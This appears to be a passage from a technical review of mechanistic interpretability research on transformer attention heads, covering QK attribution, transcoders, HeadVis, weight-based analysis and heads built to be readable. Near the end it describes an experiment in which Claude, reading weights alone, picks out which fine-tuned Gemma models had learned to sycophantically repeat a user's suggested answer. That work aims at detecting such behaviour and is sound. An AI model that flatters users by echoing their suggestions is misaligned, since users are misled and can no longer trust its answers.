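In this view, all but one of the 12 heads fall into three groups. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the previous five tokens, which suits detokenisation. Heads 1 and 5 attend to duplicate tokens. In heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the position factor decays over roughly 50 tokens, and the token factors depend little on the current token. Head 11 fits none of them, despite its high score for finding pairs.

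In the six heads with the slow decay, competition for attention almost disappears. The denominator adds up the factors of dozens of tokens, so it is similar in most texts. If a head spreads its attention evenly over m unrelated tokens, the variance of the denominator is only 1/m of the variance of a single token's factor. Each source token therefore adds a nearly fixed amount to the output, whatever the other tokens are. Together, the six heads produce something like a weighted tally of the last 50 tokens.

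A researcher used this approximation to predict which passages activate certain neurons in the first MLP, such as one that responds to religious texts. The predictions mostly fell on the right side of the neurons' thresholds, but individual values were off by about 0.5. The approximation doesn't work for heads 3, 4 and 7, which attend to few tokens and have very uneven token factors. Readers of a one-layer model's tables could check for these two properties to decide which heads' rules they can add up.

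### From tokens to features

Above the first layer, no single token accounts for the vector at a position. Researchers can still approximate the vector as a sum of learned features, using sparse autoencoders like those behind the rules extracted from GPT-2. If feature f has direction d_f and activation a_f(i) at position i, then

x_i = Σ_f a_f(i) d_f + b + r_i

where b is a fixed bias and r_i is whatever the features fail to capture. Putting this into the formula for the attention score gives

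score_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) (d_f^T W_QK d_g) + terms containing b or r

This is QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues used in July 2025 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Others had tried the same expansion in less depth. The expression in brackets depends only on the weights and corresponds to an entry in the QK table. If each position had a single feature for its token, with an activation of 1, the double sum would reduce to one entry of that table. With 50 active features at each position, each head has 2,500 terms, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

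In one example, Haiku answers "Yes" to the statement that the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Two groups of heads attend from the colour word back to "banana". In the first group, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score and the pair "red" and "banana" lowers it. In the second group, the signs are reversed. The first group's output signals a plausible property, which leads to "Yes", and the second group's output signals a mismatch, which leads to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that.

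To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the queries of these heads. The first group stopped attending to "banana", the second group started attending to it, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check sums. They distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again without clear signs that the model first calculates the total.

These rules have the same form as the two for "keep". The source is "banana" in both, and the output has to depend on whether the current token is "yellow" or "red". A single head would promote both answers. Haiku avoids this error by using separate heads with opposite preferences, so the choice of head distinguishes the two cases, which a single OV column can't do.

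QK attribution explains attention scores but not attention weights. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the competing tokens that mattered, so someone who wants to know why a head ignored a token still has to compare the scores at other positions by hand.

Features also help show how much of a model can still be read directly in terms of tokens at each depth. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared features with the embedding and unembedding matrices, without running the model on any text. They counted a feature as readable if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in early layers detect a recognisable group of input tokens, but almost none do after the first third of the model. Features that promote a recognisable group of output tokens are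 nearly absent at the start, but make up more than half of the features in the last layer.

The exact shares depend on the threshold used, but the trend with depth held when Liu and Deng changed it. A skip-trigram needs readable tokens at both ends, which few layers in this model have. In Gemma 2, by contrast, readable features are most common in the first and last layers by both measures, perhaps because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

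Liu and Deng checked the output side by switching features off. Removing a readable feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a matched unreadable one in 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8–7.1 for readable features and 0.02–0.13 for unreadable ones.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divides a head's weights into components. It examines head 4.11 of GPT-2 small (layer 4, head 11), which attends to the previous token. In a sentence where "went" follows "John", editing one group of components greatly changed the attention from "went" to "John". This suggests that the head also responds to "went" coming after a name, so even a head with a simple positional label may contain rules about what the tokens are.

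### Looking for separate rules in an attention layer

If a large model contains skip-trigrams, researchers would like to extract each one as a separate unit. Anthropic researchers reported several attempts in 2025. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like early findings that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper.

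Their first attempt was a replacement layer with many more heads than the original, which they trained to reproduce the original's output. A penalty kept each head simple. For each head it was

(‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where ‖W‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A small calculation shows why this should separate skip-trigrams but keep copying together. Let β be 0.75, and suppose a layer contains four independent skip-trigrams, each of which needs one dimension of strength 1 in both matrices. Put together in one head, they cost (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8, but in four heads they cost only 4.

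An induction head differs because any matching token can trigger the copying of any other token. With four dimensions for matching and four for copying, it also has a cost of 8 as a single head, but splitting it into simple heads would require one for each of the 16 combinations, at a total cost of 16.

Some heads in the replacement layer held specific skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and the researchers suspected they hadn't found a good way to train the layer. They think the approach can probably work, though not easily.

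The researchers then trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Each feature detects something at the source position, moves it to the current position through a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and adds a fixed vector to the output there.

With each feature restricted to one head, matching the same error usually took two to four times as many active features. The restricted features were also harder to interpret because they more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. This is moderate evidence that the layer spreads rules over several heads, as in the toy models of shared rules.

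The researchers also used the transcoders to test whether skip-trigrams are a distinct kind of rule. A skip-trigram needs only one OV dimension, since attending to its source always adds the same vector. Copying needs many dimensions, because each source token requires a different output. Each transcoder feature has just one dimension, so a rule with many should appear as a large group of features that use the same mixture of heads. If models had two distinct kinds of rule, there should be many small groups and a few large ones. Instead, the researchers found a smooth range of group sizes, however many groups they asked for, and found the same when they looked at two layers together. Some rules may therefore be in between, carrying more than one dimension but much less than a whole token.

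Jermyn and colleagues also examined the separation of the two tables by comparing sparse autoencoders with transcoders. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns what information is present at a position without considering where it will go, while a transcoder learns what moves and where it goes together. In one comparison, the transcoder features were only slightly cleaner. In another, the researchers required the transcoder to use an autoencoder's features. This made the features much harder to interpret and mostly gave similar or worse errors for the same number of active features. They conclude that the conditions for where information moves and what moves are probably coupled. A complete rule would then often be a more natural unit to read than a single entry in the QK or OV table.

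They had less success explaining why heads attend where they do. Their method represented each attention score as a sum of simple interactions between query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method explained, and adding more made no difference.

### One head across many texts

A researcher who studies a head on a narrow task can easily mistake one of its uses for its only use. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 4 May, introduced a tool that shows what a head does across ordinary text. The tool displays the head's attention on many examples, plots its queries, keys and outputs to show whether they form clusters, and calculates QK attributions for any pair of positions. By June, Lin and Chanin (2026) had made it available for 37 models with more than 36,000 heads in all (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions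 and more SAEs*).

One head in Haiku 3.5 was already known to help measure the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed two more uses. The tokeniser splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. The head also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The three uses form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and together they cover most of the examples.

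The head attends strongly from the years 1000 to 1986 but, surprisingly, not from 1987 to 1999. The researchers found this limit only by trying every year, because neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had shown it. For a head in the first layer, they could have compared the scores for "986" and "987" directly in the QK column for "1", allowing for the other scores in each row.

A second head shows how misleading tokens can be in a middle layer. Its attention seemed to connect places and people at random. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended most from the country to the foreign city. The head's query for a country points away from the keys of that country's cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is almost unrelated to the keys of other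 cities (+0.01).

But in ordinary text the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written features related to Zambia at "a", and the later head attended to those features. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. A token table would show only a link between "Ivory" and "a", without the features that explain it.

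Luger and colleagues examined one pair of positions at a time, so they would have missed rules that depend on competition between source tokens. They also say that nobody has a confirmed example, in a real language model, of a rule that makes sense only when several heads are considered together. This makes the 2025 evidence for shared rules less conclusive, since it came from how well different replacements fit rather than from a worked example.

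### Reading heads from weights alone

Some studies from 2026 avoid running the model at all, as the original tables did. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, look for heads that read what an earlier head wrote. A head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and its queries, keys and values each read from another. The projection kernel measures how far two such subspaces overlap:

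PK = Σ_m cos² θ_m

The angles θ_1 to θ_64 measure how closely the two subspaces line up, direction by direction. If the subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise at right angles, the kernel is 10. If they are identical, it is 64. For two random subspaces of the same size in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the kernel averages about 5.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The test was whether the top-ranked pairs of heads contained heads with known roles in indirect object identification. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the projection kernel averaged 0.395, compared with 0.265 for the composition score that Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021. A quarter of the heads counted as correct, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.25. The kernel did worse than three other measures at matching outputs to values, scoring 0.289 against 0.305, 0.409 and 0.428. *Interpreting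 Language Model Parameters* compares heads within a layer and finds only very weak signs that they read from more distinct subspaces than they write to.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also listed the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie closest to each head's output subspace. For head 4 of layer 9 these were personal pronouns, and for head 6 of layer 10 many were about politics. The lists for early heads were hard to interpret. None of the lists show whether a head raises or lowers the logits of these tokens, or which source tokens trigger it, so they are much less informative than an OV column.

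An AI model can now do some of this reading. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated, with Claude Opus 5.5, a study in which Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. In one experiment, Claude received the middle blocks of three small language models that predict text one character at a time. Each model had four layers of six heads. Kundu removed the embeddings and unembeddings, which made it impossible to compute token tables. Claude could do calculations on the weights but could not run the models. It had to find both the induction heads and the heads that attend to the previous character, and to identify the language of the training text.

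In all 15 attempts, Claude's answer included the head that had the strongest induction behaviour when Kundu ran the full model. It often listed extra heads with weak scores, which lowered its average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for induction heads to 0.70. Its average F1 for previous-character heads was 0.78. Claude multiplied out each head's QK and OV matrices and checked which later heads read the output of earlier ones, although the prompt didn't suggest this. It failed to identify the training language, answering "English" every time, even for models trained on Python code and on Japanese written in Latin letters.

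A second experiment is closer to reading an OV table. Kundu trained three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models on questions in which the user suggests an answer. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat the suggestion. Claude had the vocabulary and embeddings this time, and calculated how strongly each head copied the answer labels A–D and 1–4 compared with random tokens. In each pair, one model's late heads copied the labels much more, and Claude correctly identified that model as the sycophantic one in all six attempts. GPT-6 Astra had failed in all four of its attempts without running the models.

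However, there were only three pairs, so someone guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The task also suits the method, since repeating a label is a form of copying, which an OV table shows best. Kundu did not switch off the heads that Claude had named from the weights, so their role remains untested.

### Heads built to be readable

Another approach is to design heads whose OV side is easier to read. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, passes each head's value vector through a sigmoid, which keeps every entry between 0 and 1. Each entry, or channel, then works as a detector that is on or off at a given token. The output matrix W_O is left unconstrained. A training penalty pushes channels to be off most of the time, clearly on or off, or both. In a second version, the channels combine two detectors, as in "A and B" or "A and not B".

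Oskin trained models with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, and counted a channel as selective if it varied with the text and was close to 0 or 1 for more than half of the tokens. With the first penalty alone, 44–62% of channels were selective, depending on the design. In the deepest layers the share reached 70–95%. One channel in layer 6 responded most to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "users" and "politicians". Only about half of the channels he examined had such a clear meaning, so a selective channel is not necessarily readable.

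Accuracy on standard tests stayed close to that of an ordinary model. But perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 109 to 190 in the strictest design, which restricted every head to simple detectors. Using both penalties reduced it to 146. Oskin trained each model only once, so small differences between designs mean little.

He had first tried to make the heads' output readable as tokens, as an OV table does in a one-layer model, by tying each head's output to the token embeddings. But the heads learned to promote common words everywhere, so their values stopped depending on the text. In the design that worked, one can read what a head detects at the source token, but not which next tokens it then promotes.
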